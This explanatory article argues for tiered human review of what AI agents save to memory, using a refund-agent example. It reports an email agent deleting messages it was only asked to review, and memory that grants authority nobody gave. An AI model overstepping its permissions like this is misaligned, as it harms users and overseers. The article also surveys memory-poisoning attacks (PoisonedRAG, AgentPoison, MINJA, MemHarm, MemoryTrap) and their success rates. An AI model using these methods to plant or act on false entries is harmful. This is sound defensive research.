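# Tiered human review of what AI agents write to memory and knowledge bases

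## What agents store and how false entries get in

Tiered human review is a way of controlling what AI agents save for later use. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it search the web, read files, send messages or change records. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes, rules and procedures that remains after the conversation in which the agent wrote them. Some can also edit their organisation's knowledge base, the shared documents and facts that staff and other agents consult. Under a tiered scheme, changes to these stores get more checking when a false entry could do more damage. Some changes take effect at once, some have to pass automatic checks, and some wait until one or more people approve them.

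An agent that relies on a misleading web page gives one bad answer, but if it also saves what it read, it can repeat that answer for months to people who have never seen the page. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone gets a false or harmful entry into a memory or knowledge base so that an agent retrieves it later. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* compares the memory to an assistant's notebook. Somebody slips in a line saying that one person's requests are already approved. The assistant works normally for days, and the damage comes only when that person makes a request and the assistant checks the notebook.

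Suppose that an online household goods company runs a support agent that answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The company's written policy, an article in its knowledge base, allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires any refund above $200 to go to a supervisor. As the agent works, it saves notes, for example that one customer prefers email, that a certain courier's tracking page runs a day late, and that broken glassware needs a photo but no return parcel. It then saves a false note that orders from the spring sale qualify for a refund up to 90 days after delivery, with no supervisor involved. After that, customers who ask about a spring order may get money that the company does not owe them, and the agent will present each payment as company policy.

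### How a saved note reaches a later answer

During a session, a language model works from its context window, which holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and whatever the agent's tools have returned. The model retains none of this after the session ends. Long-term memory is stored outside the model, in files or a database, and software copies parts of it into the context window in later sessions.

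*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of long-term memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as the $200 limit. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds steps that the agent loads and follows when it gets a matching task, such as refunding a damaged item. Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory as the target that gives an attacker the most power, because a false procedure directly governs what the agent does, while a false fact only feeds into its reasoning.

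A support agent may have hundreds of notes and needs only a few of them for any one question. The usual way to pick them is by similarity. When the agent saves a note, a small neural network, the encoder, turns the text into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Training has shaped the encoder so that texts about similar things get embeddings that point in similar directions. When a question comes in, the same encoder turns the question into an embedding too, and the software compares it with every stored one. The standard measure is cosine similarity,

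cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they lie at right angles. The software then copies the *k* best-scoring entries into the context window, and the model reads them along with the question. In the experiments that Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, ran on poisoning and its detection, the encoder produced 384 numbers per text, the store held 1,000 entries and *k* was 5. Gowda gives 100 to 1,000 entries as the typical size of one user's active memory.

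If a customer asks whether she can still return a lamp she bought in the spring sale, the genuine 30-day rule might score 0.6 against her question, the false spring-sale note 0.7 and the note about the courier 0.1. These scores are invented, but the order is what one would expect. The false note scores highest because it and her question are both about spring-sale returns. The formula does not consider whether an entry is true, who wrote it or how old it is.

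Agents also differ in when they read their memory. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a bad entry is in the model's context whether or not anyone asks about its subject. This difference greatly affects how often poisoned entries do harm.

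### Private memory, shared memory and the knowledge base

Private memory serves one agent working for one user. A false note there misleads the same person repeatedly, but the harm doesn't spread to other users. Shared memory serves several users or several agents. If the support agent keeps one pool of notes for all its customers, a note that one customer talked it into saving can determine whether another customer gets a refund.

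Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that an infected entry rarely stays isolated, because agents pass context between users' chats and to subagents, the helper agents that do background work. An agent that reads another agent's memory inherits any errors in it. Habler also worries about what he calls trust laundering, the mixing of untrusted data with trusted data until the result looks like ordinary reasoning. An entry's untrusted origin is lost as trusted components summarise it, repeat it or save it again.

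Both people and agents read the institutional knowledge base, staff cite it to settle arguments, and someone in the organisation is usually responsible for each article. Agents search it much as they search their own notes, by embedding and similarity, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An entry can also move from a narrower store to a wider one, which is called promotion. If the support agent's note about the spring sale becomes a knowledge-base article, human staff start granting 90-day refunds too. An agent that later checks its own note against the knowledge base will find that the two agree, because the article was copied from the note.

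### What separates poisoning from its neighbours

In prompt injection, the better-known attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them instead of doing what its user or operator wanted. The effect typically disappears when the conversation ends, according to David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT firm Conscia, who is quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). Memory poisoning targets what the agent may remember afterwards, so the agent can act on the planted material weeks later in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker.

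Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap in practice, because an injected instruction is one common way to get an entry saved. But a document can also state a false refund rule without containing any instruction, and an agent looking for useful facts may save the rule. According to Dash and colleagues, poisoning works only if the agent writes something to memory, the attacker controls what it writes, and the agent retrieves the entry in a later session and is influenced by it. A poisoned entry has to be written successfully only once, whereas a prompt injection has to be in the context window every time it is to have an effect.

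The delay makes testing harder. The study described in the Homeland Security Newswire article covered 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. Evaluations that judged one step at a time could miss attacks that worked by slow drift or lay dormant until triggered, and these attacks became apparent only in later interactions.

Evidence injection is a third problem, in which an attacker plants false material in the sources that an agent or a reviewer consults, so that a false entry appears to have support. For example, an attacker might put a fake page about the spring sale online so that anyone who looks up the 90-day rule finds it confirmed. The page itself might never enter the agent's memory.

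### Editing the store directly

Researchers make very different assumptions about what an attacker can access, and an attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows which assumptions were made. The first well-known attacks, from 2024, relied on broad access.

In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues wrote documents and added them to the collection that a retrieval system searches. They tuned the text so that the system would retrieve it for chosen questions and produce the answers they wanted. Gowda cites success rates above 90% on collections of a million documents, so size alone probably doesn't protect a collection from an attacker who can add documents and knows which questions to target. At the refund company, the attacker would be someone able to edit the knowledge base, perhaps a contractor with an account or an intruder with a stolen password.

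AgentPoison, by Chen and colleagues, requires even more of the attacker, who must write entries to the agent's memory and also get a particular phrase, the trigger, into the victim's query. Chen and colleagues optimised the trigger so that any query containing it lands close to the poisoned entries in embedding space. According to Gowda, they reported retrieving a poisoned entry at least 80% of the time.

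Gowda reran the attack and found that the outcome depends almost entirely on that trigger. When the victim's query contained it, the software retrieved a poisoned entry every time. With plain queries, which some earlier reproductions had used, the rate was 25%. The trigger raised the cosine similarity between the query and the poisoned entry from about 0.45 to about 0.78, enough to rank the poisoned entry above every legitimate one in the store. AgentPoison is therefore highly effective for an attacker who controls both the store and the wording of customers' questions, though an attacker with that much control has little more to gain from it.

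Retrieval is also only half of the attack. Gowda splits the total success rate into two factors,

total success = (share of target queries that retrieve a poisoned entry) × (chance that the agent then does the harmful thing).

For the second factor in AgentPoison, Gowda uses the original work's figure of 68%. The measured figure for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, was 20% when the model only wrote text and 48% when it could call tools. The 48% figure is the relevant one for an agent that issues refunds.

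Mem0, a widely known memory product, uses a language model to rewrite each item before saving it. The rewriting destroyed AgentPoison's carefully tuned wording, so the attack's retrieval rate fell to zero. Stores that keep the text exactly as it arrived remained fully exposed. Rewriting does not protect against a false rule in plain English, because the rule survives a paraphrase.

### Asking ordinary questions

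An attacker with no access to the store may still be able to talk to the agent, and many agents automatically save records of their conversations. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses this, called MINJA. An ordinary user sends a series of ordinary-looking queries, and the agent saves its own flawed reasoning from answering them. Those records later mislead the agent when someone else asks a related question. If a support agent keeps one memory for all customers, any customer could try this attack.

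TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives MINJA success rates of more than 95% for injection (getting the bad record into memory) and more than 70% for the whole attack. Gowda quotes 98.2% for injection. But in Gowda's own test, against a store of 1,000 entries, only 14% of the victims' queries retrieved a poisoned record. Multiplying that by the 76% chance of harmful action, which Gowda takes from the original work, gives an overall rate of about 11%.

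The same attack scores above 95% in one place and 14% in another partly because the two figures measure different things. The high figure counts records written, and the low one counts records retrieved when it mattered. An entry can sit in a store for years without being retrieved. A fairer comparison is between the reported 70% for the whole attack and Gowda's 11%, which is still more than a sixfold gap.

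Most of the remaining difference seems to come from competition between entries. Gowda put 10 poisoned entries into a store whose legitimate entries covered seven different categories, including calendar events, task reminders, configuration settings and facts. The model receives only five entries per query. MINJA has no trigger to push its records up the ranking, so their retrieval depends on topic alone, and Gowda reports that the growth of the store diluted the attack by a factor of 4.6. TechRadar also cites a January 2026 paper's caveat that the high rates were obtained under idealised conditions. However, Gowda attacked a synthetic store rather than the agents that Dong and colleagues had attacked, so the 14% measures what happens to such records in a large and varied memory and does not directly refute their result.

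When Gowda switched to a store whose entries were much closer in subject, built from encyclopaedic question-and-answer passages plus filler, retrieval rose from 14% to 58%. The higher figure looks like the better guide to a support agent's exposure, because the agent's memory and the questions it gets are all about orders, deliveries and refunds.

A low retrieval rate per query also adds up over many queries. If each query independently has a 14% chance of retrieving the poisoned record, the chance that at least one of 16 queries retrieves it is 1 − 0.86¹⁶, or about 91%. Gowda estimates that a user's chance of exposure passes 90% within four sessions. These figures measure exposure, not harm. In Gowda's text-only test, GPT-4o-mini never acted on a MINJA record it had retrieved, while GPT-2, a much older model without safety training, did so 17% of the time.

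Gowda also tested InjecMEM, an attack that needs only one interaction with the agent. It did even worse, with a retrieval rate of 7% in the varied store.

### Leaving text where the agent will read it

An attacker's weakest position, and the most common in practice, is to have no contact with the agent. The attacker publishes or sends something and waits for the agent to read it while working. According to a list by the security company Forcepoint, reported in IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, such text can hide in web pages, shared documents, support tickets, email footers, chat messages, PDFs with hidden text and knowledge-base articles. A support agent reads several of these all day. In Forcepoint's demonstration, a travel assistant read text on a web page that was hidden from human visitors, saved it as a trusted fact and later recommended a fake booking provider to a user who asked for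 travel advice.

Dash and colleagues give the fullest account of this route. They assume an attacker who cannot read or change the memory or pose as the user, and who does not know which model the agent runs on. They exclude direct edits and memories shared by several users, so their results don't cover attacks like MINJA. Within that scope, they identify four write channels, the ways an agent comes to write to its long-term memory.

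Agents write to memory through four channels. The simplest is an explicit instruction. A supervisor types "remember that broken glassware needs a photo", and the agent stores exactly that. This becomes a problem when the instruction comes from a customer's attachment and the agent still obeys it. In the second channel, the system prompt contains a standing policy to save anything relevant or useful, and the model judges what qualifies. The third is compaction, in which the agent saves a summary of what has happened when the context window fills up or the session closes. In the fourth, the agent writes up the steps it took as a reusable skill after it finishes an unfamiliar task, recovers from an error or takes a correction from the user.

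In the last three channels, the model chooses what to save and how to word it, without anyone asking for that particular entry. A company that reviews only what its staff tell the agent to remember will miss most of what the agent saves.

Nine structural vulnerabilities let attackers use these channels. Two are in the model. It receives all its input as a single stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and data, and it cannot reliably attribute statements to their sources once several sources share the context window. Two more are in the prompts. Operators word the policy on what to save so vaguely that a well-phrased falsehood fits it, and they write compaction prompts without an instruction to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart.

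The remaining five are in the agent's architecture. Typically nothing checks what the model decides to save before it enters the store. Customers' messages, retrieved documents, tool output and old memories all share one context. An outsider can influence when compaction happens by sending long inputs that fill the context window, and so can arrange for planted text to be there at the time. No one inspects a new skill before the agent saves it. An agent that refines its own skills can also make a bad one worse, because it treats every run that finishes without an error as proof that the steps are right, even if the skill is a refund procedure that skips the supervisor.

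Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack from these weaknesses. To measure them, they built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering work such as email, web browsing, calendars and file handling. In each case, the agent first does a task that exposes it to the planted text, and a language-model judge checks whether the attacker's message is in the agent's memory. Then a user asks something related in a new session, and a language-model judge decides whether the agent's response reflects the planted entry. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of attempts that got the entry written, and the second is the share of those written entries that influenced the later session. The refund examples are illustrations, not items from the benchmark.

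| Attack class | What it would look like for the refund agent | Write channel | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | A document tells the agent to remember a refund rule | Explicit instruction | 18.3% / 44.2% | 42.7% / 86.3% |
| Conditional command insertion | The instruction takes effect once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | Explicit instruction | 67.9% / 13.8% | 76.0% / 92.8% |
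| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | The same false rule recurs across what the agent reads, so that the summary keeps it | Compaction | 45.1% / 11.3% | 85.2% / 69.9% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false rule appears as ordinary company information | Standing policy in the system prompt | 8.3% / 5.9% | 64.5% / 42.1% |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record describes a past refund that went well | Standing policy in the system prompt | 31.7% / 11.7% | 73.3% / 35.5% |
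| Skill-procedure insertion | A task includes a harmful step, and the agent saves the whole sequence as a skill | Experience to procedure | not applicable | 58.3% / 61.7% |

Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the first number alone, which averages 34% on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. The success rate of the whole attack is the product of the two numbers. Calculated for each class and then averaged, it is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The contrast between the two systems is starkest for the false rule worded as ordinary information, which automatic screening has most trouble with, where the rate is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES.

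Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from how their builders set up the memory. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save. It compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, a threshold that planted text easily reaches, and it loads what it has saved into every new session. These choices also help an agent get better at long tasks. Dash and colleagues conclude that the more freely an agent writes and retrieves, the easier it is to poison. An operator can greatly reduce the risk by having the agent save less, but the agent then learns less.

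The exact percentages deserve some caution because they all come from a single model. For email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues also put the planted text next to the user's request, labeled as untrusted external data, instead of having the agent fetch it. A live agent gets no such label, so the real rates could well be higher.

### How real the threat is

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of the most serious software risks, gives the problem its own category, ASI06 (Memory & Context Poisoning), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The list cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as an example.

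The best-documented case in a widely used product is MemoryTrap. Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco found that they could take over the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer asked the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source, and the agent offered to install the required packages. Once the developer agreed, code in the project rewrote the agent's memory files and global settings. The changes affected every other project and every later session, even after a reboot. In the version that Habler and Chang tested, the first 200 lines of the memory files went straight into the system prompt, where the model treated them as high-authority instructions. When they asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret access key, it recommended putting the key directly into the shared source code and gave no warning.

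Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer go into the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it regards the user of the machine as fully trusted, along with any script that runs as that user, and that it expects users to vet the software they install. This position has some merit, because an attacker who can run code on a developer's computer has many other ways to do damage. MemoryTrap is much more alarming as a way to stay on the machine unnoticed than as a way to get in. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the ASI06 entry who also works at Cisco calls the 2.1.50 change the right fix for the path the researchers had found. The fix takes authority away from the memory files but does not check what goes into them.

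MemoryTrap was a demonstration by researchers, while Microsoft (2026) is the best first-hand report of attempts on real users. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts meant to plant something in the assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. Typically, clicking a "Summarize with AI" button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were legitimate businesses, including one security vendor. Free software lets anyone with a website make such buttons.

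Microsoft says the scale and variety of the cases suggest that the technique is already widespread. In O'Flaherty's November 2026 article, however, Kasabji says attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly. Both can be true, because Microsoft found companies using it for marketing, much as they have long manipulated search rankings, while Kasabji is talking about criminals. Microsoft's cases are solid evidence that ordinary businesses will write to other people's assistants when they stand to profit, and a customer who wants a 90-day refund has a similar motive. There is little evidence so far of actual harm from poisoned memories. Microsoft counted attempts, found that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

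### A gate in front of the store

Of the nine vulnerabilities, a review scheme most directly addresses the missing check between the decision to save and the store. The scheme adds a check there for every memory write, meaning any addition, change, merger or deletion that an agent makes in a store that outlasts the session. The agent proposes the write, and software holds it in staging, where no agent can retrieve it. The software then assigns the write to an approval tier, a class of writes that share the same checks and required approvers.

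For the refund company, a note that one customer prefers email could be saved immediately, with a record of its source. The note about the slow courier might have to pass an automated check of its wording and source. The 90-day rule would need approval from the person responsible for refund policy. If the agent tried to add that rule to the knowledge base, where all staff and agents would follow it, the company might require a second approver. After approval, the software saves exactly the text the reviewer saw and keeps the previous version so that it can be restored. Deletions need the same review, because an agent that loses its note about the $200 limit will pay out as freely as one with a false note that no limit exists.

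## Why entries that steer later reasoning need review

When the support agent pays a refund, the customer gets a message and the payment appears in the day's records, where somebody can question it. When the agent saves the note about 90-day refunds on spring-sale orders, nothing visible happens. Yet a wrong note can cost the company more than one wrong refund for a lamp, because the agent may rely on the note for many later orders.

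Most notes will never do that much damage, so a review scheme has to pick out the reasoning writes, which are the notes that later reasoning will use as a premise, rule, procedure or permission. It has to do this when a note is saved, and at that point harmful and harmless notes can look much the same.

### Seven kinds of entry

Entries differ in how many later decisions they affect and how much they leave for the agent to decide. The table orders the kinds of entry from weakest to strongest influence and gives an example of a false entry for each.

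| Kind of entry | A false one at the refund company | How it enters later reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A certain customer likes to get phone calls | It changes the manner of replies to one person |
| Fact | A courier's tracking page runs three days late | The agent weighs it against other evidence, such as the order record |
| Summary | An earlier chat ended with a promise of a refund | It stands in for a conversation the agent can no longer read |
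| Lesson learned | Asking for photos of broken glass only annoys people | It changes how the agent handles every similar case |
| Procedure or skill | The steps for damaged items, minus the supervisor | The agent carries out the whole sequence when a task matches |
| Rule | Spring-sale orders qualify for a refund for 90 days | It settles every case it covers |
| Record of permission | The supervisor has already approved refunds above $200 | It removes the check that would have caught other mistakes |

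Procedures rank well above facts here, as they did for Dash and colleagues. Permissions come last because the company has a supervisor review large refunds to catch the agent's errors, and a false approval on file lets errors from any other source through as well.

This order is a judgement, and the experiments behind it compare only a few of the kinds at a time. The labels can also mislead. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that the user likes outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may file the claim as a preference, the lowest kind in the table, and forward every later invoice. Entries also change kind as the agent processes them. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that local facts tend to become broad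 rules in stores built from an agent's reflections. For example, a record that one customer was refunded after 45 days because the courier lost her parcel could become a lesson that late refunds are fine when the courier is at fault. Someone sorting writes should therefore ask which later decisions an entry would change, and treat its kind as a first guess at the answer.

### Counterfactual memory regret

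Zou and colleagues put a number on that question. For each later task they fix a list of checks in advance, such as whether the agent sent the right file to the right person. The loss on a task is the share of checks that the agent fails,

L = 1 − (checks passed / checks in total),

so it runs from 0 to 1. They then run the same tasks on two copies of the agent that differ only in one memory entry. The counterfactual memory regret of the edited entry is the expected difference,

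CMR = E[L with edited memory − L with clean memory],

where the expectation averages over the later tasks and over the randomness in the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the refund company tests its agent on ten typical requests, with three checks each: whether it pays the right amount, gets a supervisor's approval where the policy requires it, and replies through the customer's preferred channel. With clean memory, the agent passes every check. After someone adds the false spring-sale rule, it fails the first two checks on the two requests that concern late spring orders worth more than $200. It loses 2/3 on each, so the CMR is (2 × 2/3) / 10, or about 0.13. If the false entry is instead the note about phone calls, the agent fails one check on one request, and the CMR is (1/3) / 10, or about 0.03. Both attacks succeeded in that the agent did what the false entry implied, but the spring-sale rule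 did four times as much damage as the phone note.

In one experimental example, the agent had to email a client a summary and the minutes of a meeting, and the attack changed only the recipient recorded in memory. In all 30 paired runs, across six memory designs, the agent passed all three checks with clean memory and failed only the recipient check with edited memory, so the CMR was 1/3. The measure's equal weighting of the checks is a weakness, because sending confidential minutes to a stranger counts as much as forgetting the attachment.

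An attack's success rate is a poor guide to how much an organisation stands to lose from it, though it is the measure attackers and testers usually care about. Zou and colleagues define it as the share of tasks that the agent completes with clean memory and fails with the edited one. To compare success with severity, they drew up a fixed list of plausible edits and chose from it using three policies. Choosing at random gave a success rate of 57.6% and a CMR of 0.683. Choosing the edits that had succeeded most often in trial runs raised the success rate to 75.3% but raised the CMR by only 0.013. Choosing the edits with the largest measured loss raised the CMR by 0.100 and still achieved a success rate of 71.3%.

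The comparison is limited because even the randomly chosen edits did a great deal of harm, so the 0.100 is an increase over an already high baseline, and because Zou and colleagues present the test as a check on their motivation within one fixed set of edits. Their main experiments suggest the same thing, though. On one benchmark with GPT-4o, the MINJA attack succeeded on 13.6% of tasks but did not measurably increase loss, with a CMR of about −0.10 and a margin of error of the same size.

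MemHarm, the attack that Zou and colleagues built around this measure, starts from a genuine note and swaps up to three details for others of the same type. In their example, which is close to the refund case, a note says that refunds above $500 need a supervisor, and the attack replaces this with a statement that a recurring account is "pre-authorized". The attacker needs copies of the agent to experiment on, which is a strong assumption, but then has to get only one ordinary-looking write into the real agent. Often a single changed detail is enough, an edit the size of changing "30 days" to "90 days". In about 74% of the 80 cases where the search could settle the question, changing one detail did nearly as much harm as changing three.

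### Sorting by consequence

A sentence with one wrong number does not look suspicious. When Zou and colleagues put a filter for injected instructions in front of the agents, MemHarm's average CMR fell only from 0.479 to 0.442, and human reviewers who did not know which entries were attacks would have kept most of them. The note about 90-day refunds needs review because of the money it would release, even if its wording is ordinary.

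A company could in principle measure the CMR of each proposed write before accepting it. MemHarm's search took a median of 359 paired runs and 33 minutes per case. Testing a proposed write should take much less, since there is only one candidate, but it is still a lot of work for a note about someone's preferred channel. It also requires a list of later tasks, and if that list omits late spring returns, the false spring-sale rule will score zero.

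People and software can partly predict consequences without running anything. One of the comparison methods ranked the candidate edits without trial runs and reached an average CMR of 0.271. Taking the first valid edit gave 0.176 and the full search gave 0.422, so the forecast achieved about two fifths of the full search's gain over the first valid edit. Zou and colleagues used it to pick attacks, but a defender deciding which writes to send to a reviewer has to make the same kind of forecast. It will miss some entries with serious consequences, which is a reason to set the threshold for review fairly low.

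### How one entry becomes several

So far the damage comes from one entry that the agent retrieves repeatedly, but the agent also writes new entries while acting on old ones. For example, it might retrieve the spring-sale rule, refund a lamp on day 70 and save a record that it refunded a spring order on day 70 as the rule allows. A later search can then return the rule, the record or both.

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark to follow this process. It arranges office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. In the basic experiments, they add one piece of attacker's text to a tool result in the first session and then let the agent do its ordinary work. The text might be designed to make the agent transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel.

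They call it persistence when a later session retrieves an entry that the agent wrote or modified in the first session, and propagation when it retrieves a descendant, an entry that picked up the poison afterwards. They also measure behavioural reach, the share of sequences in which the agent does what the attacker wanted at least once after the first session. A stricter version is the share of later tasks in which it does so.

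The table gives results for five memory systems on sequences that stay within one kind of work, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. Each pair lists the result for plain attack text first, then the result for attack text that another model improved over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Share of those that retrieved a descendant | Later tasks in which the attack worked | Sequences in which it worked at least once |
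|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% / 93% | 40% / 63% | 21% / 44% | 46% / 71% |
| Graphiti | 33% / 31% | 18% / 37% | 8% / 9% | 25% / 30% |
| Letta | 65% / 72% | 23% / 54% | 15% / 46% | 17% / 51% |
| Mem0 | 57% / 72% | 22% / 46% | 8% / 21% | 15% / 40% |
| Memora | 86% / 93% | 38% / 52% | 20% / 30% | 39% / 67% |

The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of what the agent saves after each session, so descendants cannot be simple copies of the first entry. They come from what the agent said and did under that entry's influence. A descendant usually appeared alongside the original, and Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established requirement or a precedent. That would explain why the improved texts both spread more and worked more often once retrieved, although the experiment shows only that the two occurred together.

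Someone watching only the first session, when the agent read the planted text and wrote to memory, would usually have seen it behave properly. With the improved text, the attack worked in that session in 4% to 26% of sequences, depending on the memory system. In all five systems, it worked in a larger share of later tasks. With Letta, it worked in the first session in 26% of sequences and in 46% of later tasks.

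As in Gowda's tests, competition from other entries weakened the effect. When Yang and colleagues first loaded each system with about 50 ordinary conversations and mixed the kinds of work, the attack worked in at most about 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora it still worked at least once in 45% of the sequences.

### Mistakes the agent saves itself

Stored mistakes can steer later reasoning even without an attacker. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a very similar output, whether or not the stored output was right. If the agent repeats a mistake and saves the new run, its memory then holds two examples of that mistake.

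The researchers compared four policies for saving past runs, using three GPT-4o-mini agents. One answers questions about health records, one plans a car's path and one classifies attacks on connected devices.

| Policy | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Save everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
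| Save what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Save what a strict check approves | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

For the first two agents, saving everything was clearly worse than learning nothing. Saving only what the model approved helped a lot on health records, but it left the driving agent worse off than a fixed memory. The strict check performed best in every case. Xiong and colleagues describe this check as human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each output with the known correct answer. Their results therefore show the benefit of a reviewer who never makes mistakes, and real reviewers will be less effective.

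These were records of past runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) suggests that lessons drawn from such records appear to be riskier. It describes a cycle in which a faulty lesson shapes how the agent does a task, the record of that task goes into memory, and the agent later draws the same faulty lesson from the record. Deleting the original lesson does not break the cycle, because the records it influenced remain, along with any lessons the agent has since drawn from them. At the refund company, someone might delete the lesson that photos of broken glass only annoy people. The agent would still have 20 records of refunds that went smoothly without a photo, and could reach the same conclusion again.

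Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored the lessons they drew for each task with agents that discarded them. On a set of simulated household tasks, an agent running on Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its lessons and 26.7% when it stored them. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding lessons also led to better results for both models on an online shopping test, by 12.3 and 6.7 points. The advantage was much smaller for the stronger model, so stored lessons may become less harmful as agents get better at drawing them. There is weaker evidence that faulty lessons lead to more faulty lessons, because Wang and colleagues found an association between earlier and later ones but didn't show that one caused the other.

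Summaries have a similar problem when an agent keeps rewriting them, because a claim that is already wrong can survive from one version to the next. *KEEPER* (2026), a paper on training models to maintain a running memory, calls this self-consistency bias.

### Permissions that grow

In February 2026 an email agent deleted more than 200 messages that its owner had asked it only to review. The owner had told it to confirm before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when it compacted its context. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites the incident as an example of a general failure in which an agent's memory comes to contain authority that nobody granted. "Endogenous" means the error arises inside the system, with no attacker.

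In one test case, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later narrows this to lunches only. Afterwards a purchasing record, which can't grant permissions, lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to the permission, and when someone asks for $6,000 worth of refreshments, the agent places the order. The same thing could easily happen at the refund company. A supervisor lets the agent approve refunds of up to $300 during a courier strike and withdraws this a week later, but a colleague's handover note still mentions the $300 limit. If the agent takes the note as current policy, it will treat the temporary permission as a standing one.

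Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as writers, which turn a history of messages into memory, and two as executors, which see only the memory and a request. When the writers updated structured records step by step, the memory falsely authorised up to 45.4% of the requests that it should have ruled out. Executors acted on this false authority in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the executors took an unauthorised action in only one of 390 trials. Both executors had made no errors with correct memory in an earlier test, so the fault lay in the stored record.

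Step-by-step updating seems to be the main cause of unauthorised actions. Averaged over the three fields tested, it led to them on 27.7% of forbidden requests, compared with 0.8% for writers that saw the whole history at once and produced structured records. An incremental writer never goes back to the original messages, so one misreading stays in the memory. Sometimes the writer misread a casual restatement as a new grant of permission. At other times it tried to save a genuine withdrawal, but the software rejected the malformed write and the old permission stayed in force. Rejecting a write can therefore also do harm if the write would have removed a permission.

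An agent's own activity can add to the error. When Cerruti and colleagues put the executor's log lines back into the history, writers created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, against 4 in a control with neutral messages. An agent that once refunded $260 may treat the log entry as proof that it is allowed to issue such refunds. The share of unauthorised actions rose by less than three points. The larger effect was on legitimate requests, where the share the agents carried out was 14.3 points below the control after three rounds.

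Automatic remedies helped but had drawbacks. Keeping a permission only if every source cited for it had the power to grant it cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three updates cut unauthorised actions to 4.3% without that loss, but it used up to three times as much input text, and later updates could corrupt the memory again. All of these cases are synthetic, so the percentages may not hold in a real office. The contrast between 99.0% and 1 in 390 is harder to dismiss, because the requests and executors were the same in both cases.

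### Is it enough to check the action?

A critic might reasonably object that notes do harm only when the agent acts on them, so the company could check refunds before paying them instead of reviewing the notes.

This works well for some harms. Suppose the payment system reads the delivery date from the order database, applies a 30-day limit set in its own code, and refuses anything above $200 unless a supervisor has entered a personal approval code. The false spring-sale note then leads to rejected payments, a few confused customers and a trail back to the note. A company that pays refunds should have such a check anyway, since it also catches errors unrelated to memory. The check works because nothing the agent writes can change the date, the limit or the approval code.

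The protection disappears when the check relies on the same entry as the action. If a second model approves refunds after reading the agent's memory, it will find the 90-day rule there and approve. When Cerruti and colleagues gave each faulty memory to both of their executors, the rates of unauthorised action differed by no more than 0.9 points in any field. They describe the violation as "invisible at execution time" because the agent is following the permissions it has on record. A human approver who sees only the agent's request and its stated reason is in much the same position. In the email example from Zou and colleagues, the subject, text and attachment matched the clean run every time, so an approver would have needed to know the client's correct address from another source to catch the error.

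A payment check also can't stop harm that involves no payment. If the false note shortens the refund period to 14 days, the agent turns customers away and the check never receives a payment request. The check also misses wrong advice given in a chat. Even when the check blocks a refund, the note stays in place, and the agent can keep deriving lessons and procedures from it.

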